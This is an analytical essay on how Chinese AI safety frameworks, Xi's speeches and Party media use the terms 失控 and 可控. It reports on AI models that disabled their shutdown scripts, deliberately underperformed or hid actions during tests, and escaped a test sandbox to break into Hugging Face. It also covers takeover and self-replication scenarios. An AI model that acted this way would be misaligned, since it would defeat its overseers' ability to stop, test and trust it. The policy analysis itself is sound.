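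The Frameworks aren't binding. The regulator called version 2.0 a "technical document" in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes version 3.0 as a 标尺 (biaochi), or "yardstick", that regulators can measure companies against even though it isn't compulsory.

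TC260 also turns the Frameworks into technical standards fairly quickly. According to Sheehan and Singer, it published a draft list of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

### Version 1.0: a system fault and a future rival

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists "loss of control" among system faults. AI systems that companies use in finance, energy, traffic and medical diagnosis may suffer "interruption, and loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks". An example would be a self-driving car that swerves after a hacker tampers with it. This is the ordinary engineering sense of the term, although a fault in a power grid could hurt many people.

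The passage on catastrophic risk comes a few pages later, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It describes AI that might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt to "seize control from humans". Humanity is clearly the controller here. TC260 doesn't say what would happen to people if the attempt succeeded, or whether they could recover.

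TC260 lists this risk under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. The two countermeasures for that category don't suit this risk well. One is filtering training data so that AI doesn't discriminate. The other is equipping AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls, which might help with a system that is still on its owner's servers but not with one that has copied itself elsewhere. TC260 separately recommends registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, so the authorities would at least know which systems to watch.

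The paragraph returned in version 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, gives it in English with an extra first step, in which AI may undergo sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. The drafters introduce the whole scenario with "it cannot be excluded". This is a weak claim about likelihood, so a reader can't infer that they expect the scenario to happen, though the passage does make a strong claim about its severity. The Tsinghua glossary drew on this passage for its much broader definition of 失控.

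Many English-speaking AI safety researchers would leave self-awareness out of a description of loss of control. An AI system trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it is self-aware, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework comes close to this view.

### Weapons knowledge that gets loose

Version 2.0 also includes a risk whose official English name, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". An English reader might picture an AI system that has taken over a missile base. The passage describes something else:

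1. Developers train AI models on very broad data, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons.
2. Some AI products can also search for documents and use them in their answers.
3. Extremists or terrorists use such a product to get the know-how, and perhaps to design, make and use a weapon.
4. The existing system of weapons controls stops working well, and every region becomes less safe.

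This is misuse, and "out of control" refers to the knowledge, which governments have tried for decades to restrict. In a similar English usage, Americans in the 1990s spoke of "loose nukes", meaning Soviet warheads that might slip out of state custody.

Version 1.0, from the year before, supports this reading. In it, TC260 listed nearly the same danger under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" and didn't mention loss of control. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make such weapons. TC260 changed the label to 失控 the following year.

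The proposed remedy, that developers keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, is also aimed at misuse. It would make a model less useful to a terrorist but would do little about a model that does not follow its developers' instructions. For loss of human control over AI, version 2.0 instead proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". Readers who are unsure what 失控 means in a Chinese policy text can often tell from the remedy the writer proposes.

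This passage is about people misusing AI, but the harm could still be catastrophic. A terrorist with an engineered virus might kill more people than a disobedient AI agent would.

### Preventing loss of control, and human survival

The most explicit link between 失控 and catastrophe is in a principle that TC260 added in version 2.0, 可信应用、防范失控 (kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong), "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says the principle is meant to keep AI's evolution "safe, reliable and controllable", to guard against "runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development", and to keep AI firmly under human control.

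"Runaway risks" is presumably China Daily's translation of 失控风险 (shikong fengxian). On its own, 防范失控 (guarding against loss of control) could refer to an ordinary accident such as a car skidding, but the words that follow "runaway risks" refer to a threat to human survival, which few ordinary accidents pose. Hong also gives 可控 as an aim, in almost the same formula as the 2017 plan. The plan used that formula after a list of worries about jobs, privacy and social stability, while Hong uses it alongside the risk of human extinction or something close to it.

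An appendix to version 2.0 lists principles for trustworthy AI, starting with human control. It calls for building a control system into the critical stages of an AI system so that humans keep "the final decision-making authority".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle's heading, officially translated as "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The text under it now reads roughly as follows: strengthen the prevention of prominent risks such as 智能体行为失控 (zhinengti xingwei shikong), "agents' behaviour going out of control"; build international consensus; set up a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response; prevent abuse and malicious use; and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

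The reference to human survival has moved from this principle to principle 1.1, where TC260 calls for timely action against risks that harm the public's rights, the public interest, national security or 人类生存发展 (renlei shengcun fazhan), "human survival and development". The corresponding sentence in version 1.0 lists only the first three kinds of harm. In the introduction to the principles in version 3.0, TC260 also calls for research into shared guidelines on AI's 灾难性风险 (zainanxing fengxian), "catastrophic risks".

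So the drafters more likely changed the wording because they were copying Xi Jinping than because they had become less worried about catastrophe. In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" and for measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use". The speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Principle 1.5, published two months after the speech, lists the same items in the same order. Officials have good reason to use a leader's new wording, so an older phrase can disappear without anyone having decided against it.

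As a result, 失控 is less clearly catastrophic in this principle than it was a year earlier. The only example given is now a misbehaving agent, which could be anything from a program that books the wrong flight to one that attacks a power grid.

### Seven uses in version 3.0

The table lists each occurrence of 失控 and 可控 in the chapter and section headings of version 3.0, and in its Chinese text up to the box on autonomous cyberattacks on page 8. The text up to that point includes the preface, all five principles and more than half of the risk classification. Translations in quotation marks are the official English, and the others are literal.

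| Place | Chinese | English | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | 确保安全可控 | ensure safety and controllability | Policy formula, used as an aim |
| Principle 1.1 | 风险可控的制度机制 | institutional mechanisms with controllable risk | Ordinary |
| Principle 1.5, heading | 防范失控 | "preventing loss of control" | AI outside human control, severity open |
| Principle 1.5, text | 智能体行为失控 | agents' behaviour going out of control | AI outside human control, severity open |
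| Box on unexpected behaviour | 操作可控性 | operational controllability | AI outside human control, severity open |
| Risks from groups of robots | 单体失控 | a single unit going out of control | Ordinary |
| Heading 4.3 | 可控的沙箱监管环境 | "controllable AI regulatory sandbox" | Ordinary |

Three of the seven uses are ordinary, three are about AI outside human control with no stated severity, and one is the general formula. None clearly refers to a catastrophe on its own, though a reader who remembers what the heading of principle 1.5 meant in version 2.0 could reasonably count that use as catastrophic. The other 40 Chinese pages, which cover countermeasures, guidelines, agents and other topics, might change these proportions.

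TC260's robot example concerns warehouses, production lines and fleets of vehicles, where many machines work together. When one machine goes out of control, the fault spreads to others, and the whole site stops or has a chain of accidents. A battery engineer could describe a battery pack in similar terms, because one overheating cell can overheat its neighbours.

### Disobedient AI without the word 失控

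Some of the most worrying passages in version 3.0 use neither 失控 nor 可控. Under the heading 行为偏离预期 (xingwei pianli yuqi), "behaviour departs from expectations", TC260 says that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities and refuse its user's instructions.

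A box then gives cases from industry reports. Some models ordered to shut down continued their task after changing or disabling the script meant to stop them. Some noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case fits an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated in August 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how their test was scored.

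TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises new challenges for AI's 操作可控性 (caozuo kekongxing), "operational controllability", and its 可中断性 (ke zhongduanxing), "interruptibility". Here 可控 means specifically that the system obeys orders. The one-click control proposed in version 2.0 would need systems to stop when ordered, and TC260 now reports that some do not.

In this account, the models misbehave because they are pursuing a task, not because they are self-aware. A passage on cyberattacks gives a stronger example, in which an agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack another system and carry out the attack without being asked.

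TC260 uses a different verb for the most extreme case. The introduction to the risk classification mentions AI that might 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi), "break away from human control". 脱离 is also used for a train carriage coming off the rails or a person leaving an organisation. Unlike 失控, the phrase specifies who the controller is. A researcher who searched version 3.0 for 失控 would therefore find the passage on the warehouse robot but miss those on models that disable their shutdown scripts and AI that breaks away from human control.

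### A controllable sandbox

The heading of section 4.3 in version 3.0 calls for a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism". Programmers use "sandbox" for an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside, while regulators use it for a trial in which a company may test a new product on a limited scale, under supervision and often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator made regulatory sandboxes popular in 2016.

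TC260 uses 沙箱 (shaxiang), "sandbox", for both software sandboxes and regulatory ones. The box on cyberattacks refers to sandbox isolation, which is the software kind. In section 4.3 the Chinese phrase is 沙箱监管环境, literally "sandbox supervision environment", so 可控 ("controllable") describes the regulators' trial rather than the AI system inside it. An English reader who skims the heading could easily mistake it for a plan to confine dangerous AI.

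Under Principle 1.1, officials should be tolerant towards AI research and use sandboxes and similar mechanisms to give new technology room to make mistakes and correct them, while keeping risk controllable (风险可控). As in the financial regulators' use of 可控, some failures are acceptable if the damage stays limited. Here the word is part of an argument for giving companies more freedom.

### AI that speeds up its own development

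The preface to version 3.0 contains the broadest worry about control in any of the three Frameworks. TC260 writes that AI already shows a 自加速 (zi jiasu, "self-accelerating") trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and 掌控 (zhangkong, "grasp and control").

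The framework states that the self-acceleration has begun, using 已 (yi), "already", but leaves open whether it will outrun human control, using 会否 (huifou), "will it or not". An English summary would be wrong to say that the framework warns that AI "will" escape human control, or that it treats recursive self-improvement as a distant hypothesis.

Here, the development of AI technology as a whole might escape control. The technology could change faster than governments can understand it, even if every AI system obeyed its operator. Version 2.0 describes a sudden leap in AI's intelligence without explaining how it would happen. Version 3.0 gives a mechanism that engineers could measure, for example by tracking how much faster each generation of models arrives.

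The preface proposes no specific response. A few lines later it gives the guiding principle of the whole document, which includes 确保安全可控 ("ensure safety and controllability"). The word 确保 ("ensure") makes this an aim, and the preface has just explained why it may be hard to achieve, so the phrase can hardly be a reassurance.

### How experts read version 2.0

Hong and Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, both wrote commentaries on version 2.0 that interpreted its references to losing control as including danger to humanity as a whole. Jiang reports that Wang saw a "major leap" in the Framework's core aim, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang described the bottom line as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

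In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer translate, Hong wrote that version 2.0 had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy. Hong's two examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving behaviour that nobody can control. Hong grouped misuse and loss of control together by severity, much as the drafters had used 失控 for both.

These commentaries are better evidence of what the words mean than of how much they matter. Wang's appeared on the internet regulator's website, where one would not expect criticism of the regulator's project. The "major leap" also seems exaggerated, since version 1.0 already included the risk of AI seizing control and most of version 2.0 is still about preventing particular risks.

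Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, are more cautious. They agree that version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, but point out that these are only a few of nearly thirty risks. They expect political content to keep driving China's binding AI rules, as it has so far. They also think the Party fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

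The phrases about human control quoted above don't mention the Party, so the second half of that comment is an interpretation. It is plausible, since Chinese officials automatically treat the state as the controller in domestic politics. The difference would hardly matter if an AI system escaped everyone's control, but it would matter a great deal if the developer could control the system and the state couldn't. Such a system would be under human control according to the plain wording, but the Party might not see it that way.

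A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, citing version 2.0 among other documents, suggests that the Chinese government sees AI safety as a subject it needs to think through but hasn't made up its mind. The Frameworks' uneven treatment of the subject fits that view quite well.

### Is the English stronger than the Chinese?

The most important phrases are mostly no more alarming in English than in Chinese, which suggests that TC260 did not write about losing control mainly to impress foreigners.

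| Passage | Chinese | Official English | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 1.5 (3.0) | 防范失控, "guard against loss of control" | "preventing loss of control" | Equal |
| Sandbox (3.0) | 可控 | "controllable" | Equal |
| Weapons knowledge (2.0) | 失控, with the knowledge as its subject | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | Equal in strength, easier to misread in English |
| AI as a rival (1.0) | 争夺控制权, "contend for control" | "attempting to seize control from humans" | English slightly stronger |

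In the last row, 争夺 (zhengduo) describes a contest that either side might win, while "seize" suggests force, though "attempting to" weakens it. China Daily translates the same passage in version 2.0 more literally as "vying with humanity for control".

The official English translation of version 3.0 doesn't seem to have been checked phrase by phrase for its effect on foreign readers. The table of contents translates 衍生 (yansheng), describing risks, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, and it misspells "management". The translators did suit foreign readers by translating 安全 in the title as "safety", the word Western researchers use for the problem of controlling AI, rather than as "security", the word in the committee's own name.

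A harder version of the objection is that the Chinese text was itself written with foreign readers in mind. Sheehan and Singer considered this for version 2.0. They saw support for it in the official translation, the calls for international cooperation, and TC260's statement that it wrote version 1.0 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But they also noted that the Frameworks had led to Chinese standards, and that TC260 released version 2.0 at a cybersecurity week in China rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. They concluded that the main audience was domestic.

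TC260 released version 3.0 at the same domestic event, held that year in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its principle on preventing loss of control is probably the most diplomatic part, since it calls for international consensus and follows a speech by Xi at an international forum. The pages on hijacked credentials, poisoned software tools and robots colliding in warehouses are harder to explain as diplomacy, because they are useful mainly to the engineers who have to prevent these problems.

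## Which sense Chinese leaders and Party media use when they write about AI

TC260 had dozens of pages to show what it meant by 失控 (out of control). Party leaders and newspapers usually give the risks of AI a paragraph or two and seldom define the word, so readers have to judge its sense from context.

### Four clues

| Clue | Suggests the ordinary sense | Suggests the catastrophic sense |
|---|---|---|
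| Grammatical subject | An emergency, a vehicle, one system in one incident | AI as a whole |
| Added words | 一度 (yidu), "for a time" | 极端 (jiduan), "extreme"; 完全 (wanquan), "completely"; 人类 (renlei), "humanity", as the victim |
| Neighbours in a list | Biased algorithms, leaked data | Weapons of mass destruction, human survival |
| Remedy | Audits, access limits, a person who checks the results | Stopping development, or shutting down systems that resist |

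None of these clues is reliable alone. The subject shows what is out of control but not how much harm follows, since the same model could delete a file or attack a power grid. The word 人类 ("humans") may also refer only to who is meant to be in control. For example, an AI agent that deletes a file against orders is not under human control at that moment, but the result is not a catastrophe.

The other risks listed alongside shikong are probably the weakest clue to its meaning, because Chinese officials list risks of very different sizes together. TC260 once listed AI seizing control from humans after discrimination and changing attitudes to work. The remedy a text proposes is often a better guide, but Party writers copy remedies from their leaders' speeches, and a copied remedy doesn't show which sense the writer meant.

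The two senses differ in how bad the harm is and whether people can recover from it. So a small incident falls under the ordinary sense even if a model causes it by acting on its own and engineers have never seen anything like it.

### One news report, two losses of control

On 26 July 2026 the China News Service, a state news agency, reported on a forum about AI ethics in Beijing. The report, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议"让AI做成好事"* (Zhao, Liu and Kong 2026), uses 失控 twice in a few paragraphs, for quite different things.

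The first use describes the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had just admitted that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had become 失控 during an internal evaluation. They broke out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Here 失控 applies to two specific models, the event is over, and the harm is a break-in at one company. The models were outside human control, but the incident was bounded, so the word has its ordinary sense.

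The second use comes from Chen Xiaoping, who heads a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China. Chen warned that failures of intelligent infrastructure and 突发事件失控 (tufa shijian shikong), "emergencies getting out of control", could cause public-safety disasters. Here 失控 describes an emergency, and presumably the authorities are the ones who lose control of it. If an AI system that directs traffic broke down during a flood and ambulances couldn't get through, 失控 in this sense would describe the flood response rather than the AI.

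Chen's sense is also ordinary. It is the older of the two, and China's emergency plans use it in instructions to officials to "control the situation". Chen spoke of disasters (灾难, zainan), while the runaway models caused none. An English reader who saw "loss of control" in both places might well take both as warnings about disobedient AI, and would then attach the word "disaster" to the wrong one.

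Zhao and colleagues also report that several scholars thought absolute safety was hard to achieve and wanted to build a 可控 (controllable) line of defence. The financial regulators use the word in a similar way.

Zeng Yi of Renmin University raised the most open-ended worry at the forum without using the word 失控. He said that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of negative human behaviour and had seen fewer than 30 of them in today's large models, so he thought many risks had not yet come to light.

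### Xi's formula before 2026

Xi has been asking for controllable AI since at least October 2018, when the Politburo held a study session on AI. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report, he tells officials to prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". The State Council's 2017 plan had used almost the same words about the development of AI, but Xi applied them to AI itself, which sounds closer to a demand about how machines behave.

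The rest of the speech doesn't develop that idea. Xi next says China needs more research on the legal, ethical and social issues that AI raises. He deals with foreign suppliers earlier and in different words, saying that China must keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". So 可控 probably doesn't mean "Chinese-made" here, but we can't tell which sense he meant because nothing shows how bad a failure he had in mind.

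At another study session, on 25 April 2025, Xi used 可控 for two different kinds of control, and China could achieve either without the other. According to the official report, which CSIS's Interpret: China (2025) prints in Chinese and English, he called for AI chips and basic software that are 自主可控 (independently controllable). He later called for laws, ethical standards and a system of 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 (technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response) to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable).

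Xi introduced the second phrase by saying that AI brings unprecedented risks, which is stronger language than anything in the 2018 report. A plan for emergencies also implies that something could go wrong suddenly. But China has emergency plans for floods and food poisoning too, so a plan for AI emergencies doesn't show how severe they are expected to be.

Party media were already using 失控 for AI by then. Zhang Xin's Global Times opinion piece on the April session, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, lists biased algorithms, data abuse, privacy leaks, deepfakes, job losses, ethical lapses, 乃至技术失控 (naizhi jishu shikong, "and even technology getting out of control"). Like 甚至 ("even") in China's paper on the Ukraine war, 乃至 marks the last item as the worst. Zhang Xin says such risks might disturb the economy and society, and perhaps threaten national security and the international order. These harms are serious,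 but a wave of deepfakes could cause them, and Zhang Xin doesn't say which risk would cause which harm.

### A word that the first report left out

Xi himself used 失控 in January 2026, though almost nobody could have known it at the time. On 30 January the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces, robots with AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. In CSIS's translation of the official report, Xi only asks officials to "guard against related risks".

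*Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the full speech four months later. Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026) lists the related risks as 技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用 (jishu shikong, lunli shifan, shuju lanyong), "technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and data abuse". *Qiushi* may have edited the speech before printing it. If it didn't, Xi used the word 失控 in the speech, and a search of the January report, where the word doesn't appear, would wrongly suggest that he hadn't.

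The subject of 失控 in this passage is technology in general, which could mean a robot, an AI model or an engineered microbe. The two terms listed beside it name familiar problems, and Xi calls for the same monitoring, warning and emergency response that he called for with AI in April 2025. Because he now applies these three measures to fusion and mobile networks too, they are a standard phrase for managing new technology, and readers can infer little from it about what he expects from AI in particular.

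### The Shanghai speech

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official English version is Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*. Besides repeating his formula of safe, reliable and controllable AI, Xi uses three other phrases about control:

- 确保安全可控 (quebao anquan kekong), "ensure that AI is secure and controllable"
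- 始终处于人类控制之下 (shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia), "always under human control"
- 防范失控的措施 (fangfan shikong de cuoshi), "measures to forestall loss of control"

The second phrase specifies who should be in control, which 可控 and 失控 leave out. It comes at the end of a sentence about laws, the usual trio, and the prevention of "abuses and malicious use". The surrounding phrases are therefore about people misusing AI, but the phrase itself would be an odd way to describe misuse, because a chatbot that a fraudster uses to write emails is still under human control.

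The third phrase appears near the end. It has no subject, so Xi doesn't say whether a model, an industry or the technology as a whole might get out of control. Xinhua's Chinese text uses the form 越是……越要 (yueshi… yueyao), "the more… the more", to say that the faster AI develops, the more promptly China and other countries must improve their measures against 失控. The English version mentions the speed of AI and the need for measures but links them less closely. In the Chinese, the danger grows with the technology, which fits a worry about very capable AI but would also fit a worry about cars, because faster cars need better brakes.

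Xi compares AI to a 千里马 (qianlima), a legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wants it to run both fast and steadily. The image goes back to the old sense of 控, reining in a horse. A horse is a better comparison for an AI agent than a skidding car, because it has a will of its own and can refuse to obey. The comparison is weaker for the harm that loss of control could cause, because a runaway horse mostly endangers its rider and a few bystanders, and eventually gets tired.

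The official English translation of this speech is inconsistent in how it translates 安全 (safety or security). It translates 安全可控 as "secure and controllable", but 安全、可靠、可控 as "safe, secure and controllable", where "secure" appears in place of "reliable" (可靠). The translator chose between "safe" and "secure", so counting those words in the English doesn't show whether the speech is about accidents or attacks.

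Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, she writes that 失控 probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. She suggests, though, that Xi's distinction between "inherent" (内生, neisheng) and "secondary" (衍生, yansheng) risks may be a sign of such concern, since a flaw in a model's design would be inherent.

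In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of a text, whereas Xi made it one of the four main points of his speech. Lu sees this as a shift in posture and leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic.

Their readings are compatible. Xi could be paying more attention to AI's risks without having decided which ones worry him most. The speech describes humans as the controllers and 失控 as something to prevent, but its wording doesn't settle how severe a loss of control is meant.

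### What Party media did with the speech

On the evening of the speech, CCTV News put the phrase about human control in its headline. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023, had already asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Its English text, published by 中国网信网, also warns of "unpredictable risks", while the Chinese text lists 可控性 (controllability) between reliability and fairness, as one desirable quality among several.

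Two days after the speech, Xinhua published a commentary on Xi's second point. The commentary explains that a "trusted" tool is safe, reliable and controllable, and adds that this isn't meant to shackle AI's development. It then refers to preventing AI technology from 失控反噬人类福祉 (shikong fanshi renlei fuzhi), "getting out of control and turning on human well-being". The verb 反噬 literally means "bite back". Chinese writers use it for an animal that attacks its owner or a spell that rebounds on the magician.

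This is the most frightening verb in any of the official texts on the speech, but the paragraphs around it are mild. The reporters' examples of danger are algorithms that widen the digital divide, people who see only news they agree with, and companies that abuse personal data. The measures they praise are an amended Cybersecurity Law, rules for deepfakes and chatbots, and ethical standards. The phrase "human well-being" fits either sense, since a data broker could harm it as surely as a rogue AI could. The commentary's meaning can't be settled, but its examples and remedies point towards the ordinary sense.

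### Paperclips on the Qiushi website

An article on the *Qiushi* website went much further on 24 July, after the Hugging Face break-in became public. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, Zhong Yan (2026) asks who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control. An article on the website has less authority than one in the journal, but the editors of a Party site chose to run it.

Zhong tells the story in some detail:

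1. OpenAI wanted to know how complex a cyberattack its models could carry out, so researchers relaxed their safety limits. They kept one firm rule, that the models could not reach the internet directly.
2. The models exploited a security flaw to get out of their isolated environment and on to the internet.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test.
4. They found a way to control its servers from a distance, and searched them.

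Zhong compares this to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the drawers in the teacher's office. The comparison fits the motive but understates the event's scale. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Zhong then turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It keeps using up materials, land and energy until the Earth is lifeless and covered in paperclips. The AI bears no malice and only removes what is in its way. Zhong concludes that checking that every sentence an AI produces is harmless can't guarantee that the whole task will be, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route that its designers never imagined.

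Zhong also cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets 完全失控, "completely out of control". Hinton has given the same range in English for the chance that AI takes over from humans, so 失控 plainly has its catastrophic sense here. Zhong quotes an opposing view from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour on to machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people consider the risk real.

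The remedies are far more modest than the danger. Zhong wants guardrails on large models, clear limits on what agents may decide, records of what they do, and Xi's monitoring, warning and emergency response, and opposes any refusal to develop or use AI. The paperclip planet is clearly not an ordinary malfunction, though the remedies alone would suggest that the article is about one. An explicit description of the harm is better evidence of the sense of "out of control" than the writer's remedy.

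Near the end, Zhong returns to the break-in, calls it 这次人工智能失控 (zheci rengong zhineng shikong), "this loss of control of AI", and cites it as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety. The same article therefore uses 失控 for both a break-in at a software company and the end of life on Earth. The argument depends on moving between the two, since the small event makes the large one seem less like science fiction. This is not dishonest, and English-speaking writers do the same with "loss of control". But a summary that reported only "*Qiushi* says AI got out of control" would not show which of the two events was meant.

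### Why People's Daily recommended open models

Meng Fanzhe's People's Daily commentary of 6 August, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), treats the same incident as a management problem. Meng writes that some of OpenAI's models became 失控 in a test and carried out every step of an intrusion without instructions, and concludes that governance has fallen behind technology. The remedies are rules for labelling AI-generated content, a compulsory national standard for agent security, and software that checks an agent's decisions against safety rules.

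Hugging Face's engineers needed help analysing the attack, but the safety guardrails on several closed models blocked their requests. The engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could download and run themselves. Meng takes this as evidence that open models make everyone safer, because more people can look for hidden risks.

That argument works well for ordinary flaws but less well for a model that might permanently escape human control, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Some people who fear catastrophe support open models, so the remedy alone doesn't settle which sense is meant. But the remedy and the subject, a few models in one test, together make the ordinary sense much more likely.

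### An "extreme" risk

The internet regulator gave its own list on 1 September, at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) carries the remarks of Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the regulator's cybersecurity bureau, who named five kinds of AI risk:

1. Built-in technical weaknesses, such as opaque reasoning and biased training data.
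2. Leaps in the abilities of models, which upset traditional security methods, and with them 极端失控风险 (jiduan shikong fengxian), "extreme loss-of-control risk".
3. Agents with wide access to a computer, which attackers can take over.
4. Misuse, from false information to dangerous biology.
5. "Technological hegemony", meaning foreign export controls and the like.

In the list, Wang Lihong separates 失控 from technical faults (the first item) and misuse (the fourth), and uses it to mean AI acting on its own beyond the limits people set. A year earlier, TC260 had blurred this distinction by applying 失控 to terrorists learning to make weapons.

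Wang Lihong uses 失控 in two ways under the second heading. The first is in 失控事件 (shikong shijian), "loss-of-control incidents", which several technology giants had reported and in which agents got around sandboxes and attacked real systems outside. These incidents were bounded and had already happened. The second is for an "extreme" (极端) risk that calls for "high vigilance". This risk is probably something worse than the incidents, because if they were already the extreme case, there would be little left to be vigilant about.

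The phrase can mean either an extreme risk of losing control or a risk of losing control in an extreme way. Both are stronger than 失控风险 alone. The sense is probably catastrophic, but Wang Lihong didn't describe the harm or mention human survival, and the verb used with the risk, 显现 (xianxian), "become apparent", suggests that officials could already see signs of it. This is still the clearest such use by a named official in these months, which shows how rarely officials say explicitly what they mean by 失控.

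### The minister who named six other risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. On 13 September he published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the internet regulator's own magazine. According to JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), he sees six risks:

- hostile forces spreading political rumours and deepfakes
- automated cyberattacks
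- espionage and leaks of data
- foreign monopolies on technology
- damage to the way officials govern society
- changes in warfare

失控 appears in none of the six. Nor does it appear in the article's title or opening paragraph, which Caixin reproduces.

The closest Chen Yixin comes to describing AI that escapes human control is a warning that popular open-source agents have a structural flaw that lets outsiders 远程操控 (yuancheng caokong), "control from a distance", the devices they run on. Here, control passes from the owner to a spy. Nearly all his other risks also have a human culprit. Even the cyberattacks, in which he expects AI to fight AI, come from "some countries and organisations". Only the fifth risk is mainly about the technology itself, and there he worries that automatic decisions make it hard to tell who is responsible.

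Chen Yixin almost certainly knew the word 失控 when he left it out. Wang Lihong had used it twelve days earlier, and TC260 published Framework 3.0 the next day. The simplest explanation is that Chen's ministry looks for spies and other enemies, and a model that misbehaves on its own isn't an enemy in that sense. The omission shows that 失控 had not become a required item in every senior official's list of AI risks, but not that Chen thinks such a model is harmless.

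### Overstepping, and a human backstop

By late October at least one expert wanted a milder word for the test incidents. Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank whose 2018 white paper used "controllable" in two senses. In Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu accepts that models have broken into real systems, taken on false identities and altered records. The academy's own tests had reproduced some of this behavior under particular conditions. But Hu writes that these events don't yet prove that AI is 普遍失控 (pubian shikong), "generally out of control", let alone conscious.

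Hu calls the incidents 行为越界 (xingwei yuejie), "overstepping in behaviour". 越界 ordinarily means crossing a line or boundary, as a footballer or a fishing boat might. The term covers incidents caused by people who trick a model, by models that look for forbidden routes to a goal, and by engineers who set up a test environment badly. Hu's remedies address these causes. For example, Hu recommends cutting a model's internet connection rather than relying on an instruction not to use it, and having a person confirm any operation that involves money or factory equipment.

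So Hu reserves 失控 for something larger than a break-in. We can't tell how severe it must be, because "generally" describes only how widespread the problem is, and many chatbots could disobey instructions without doing serious harm. But Hu's sentence shows that the word had become strong enough for a specialist to want to use it sparingly.

Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, shows no such caution in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a People's Daily article of 1 December. The article uses 安全可控 (safe and controllable) eleven times and 失控 once, in a sentence that divides AI's risks into two groups. The first contains model errors, data abuse and deepfakes. The second contains public-safety and ethical problems that arise from 系统失控 (xitong shikong), "systems getting out of control", and from malicious misuse.

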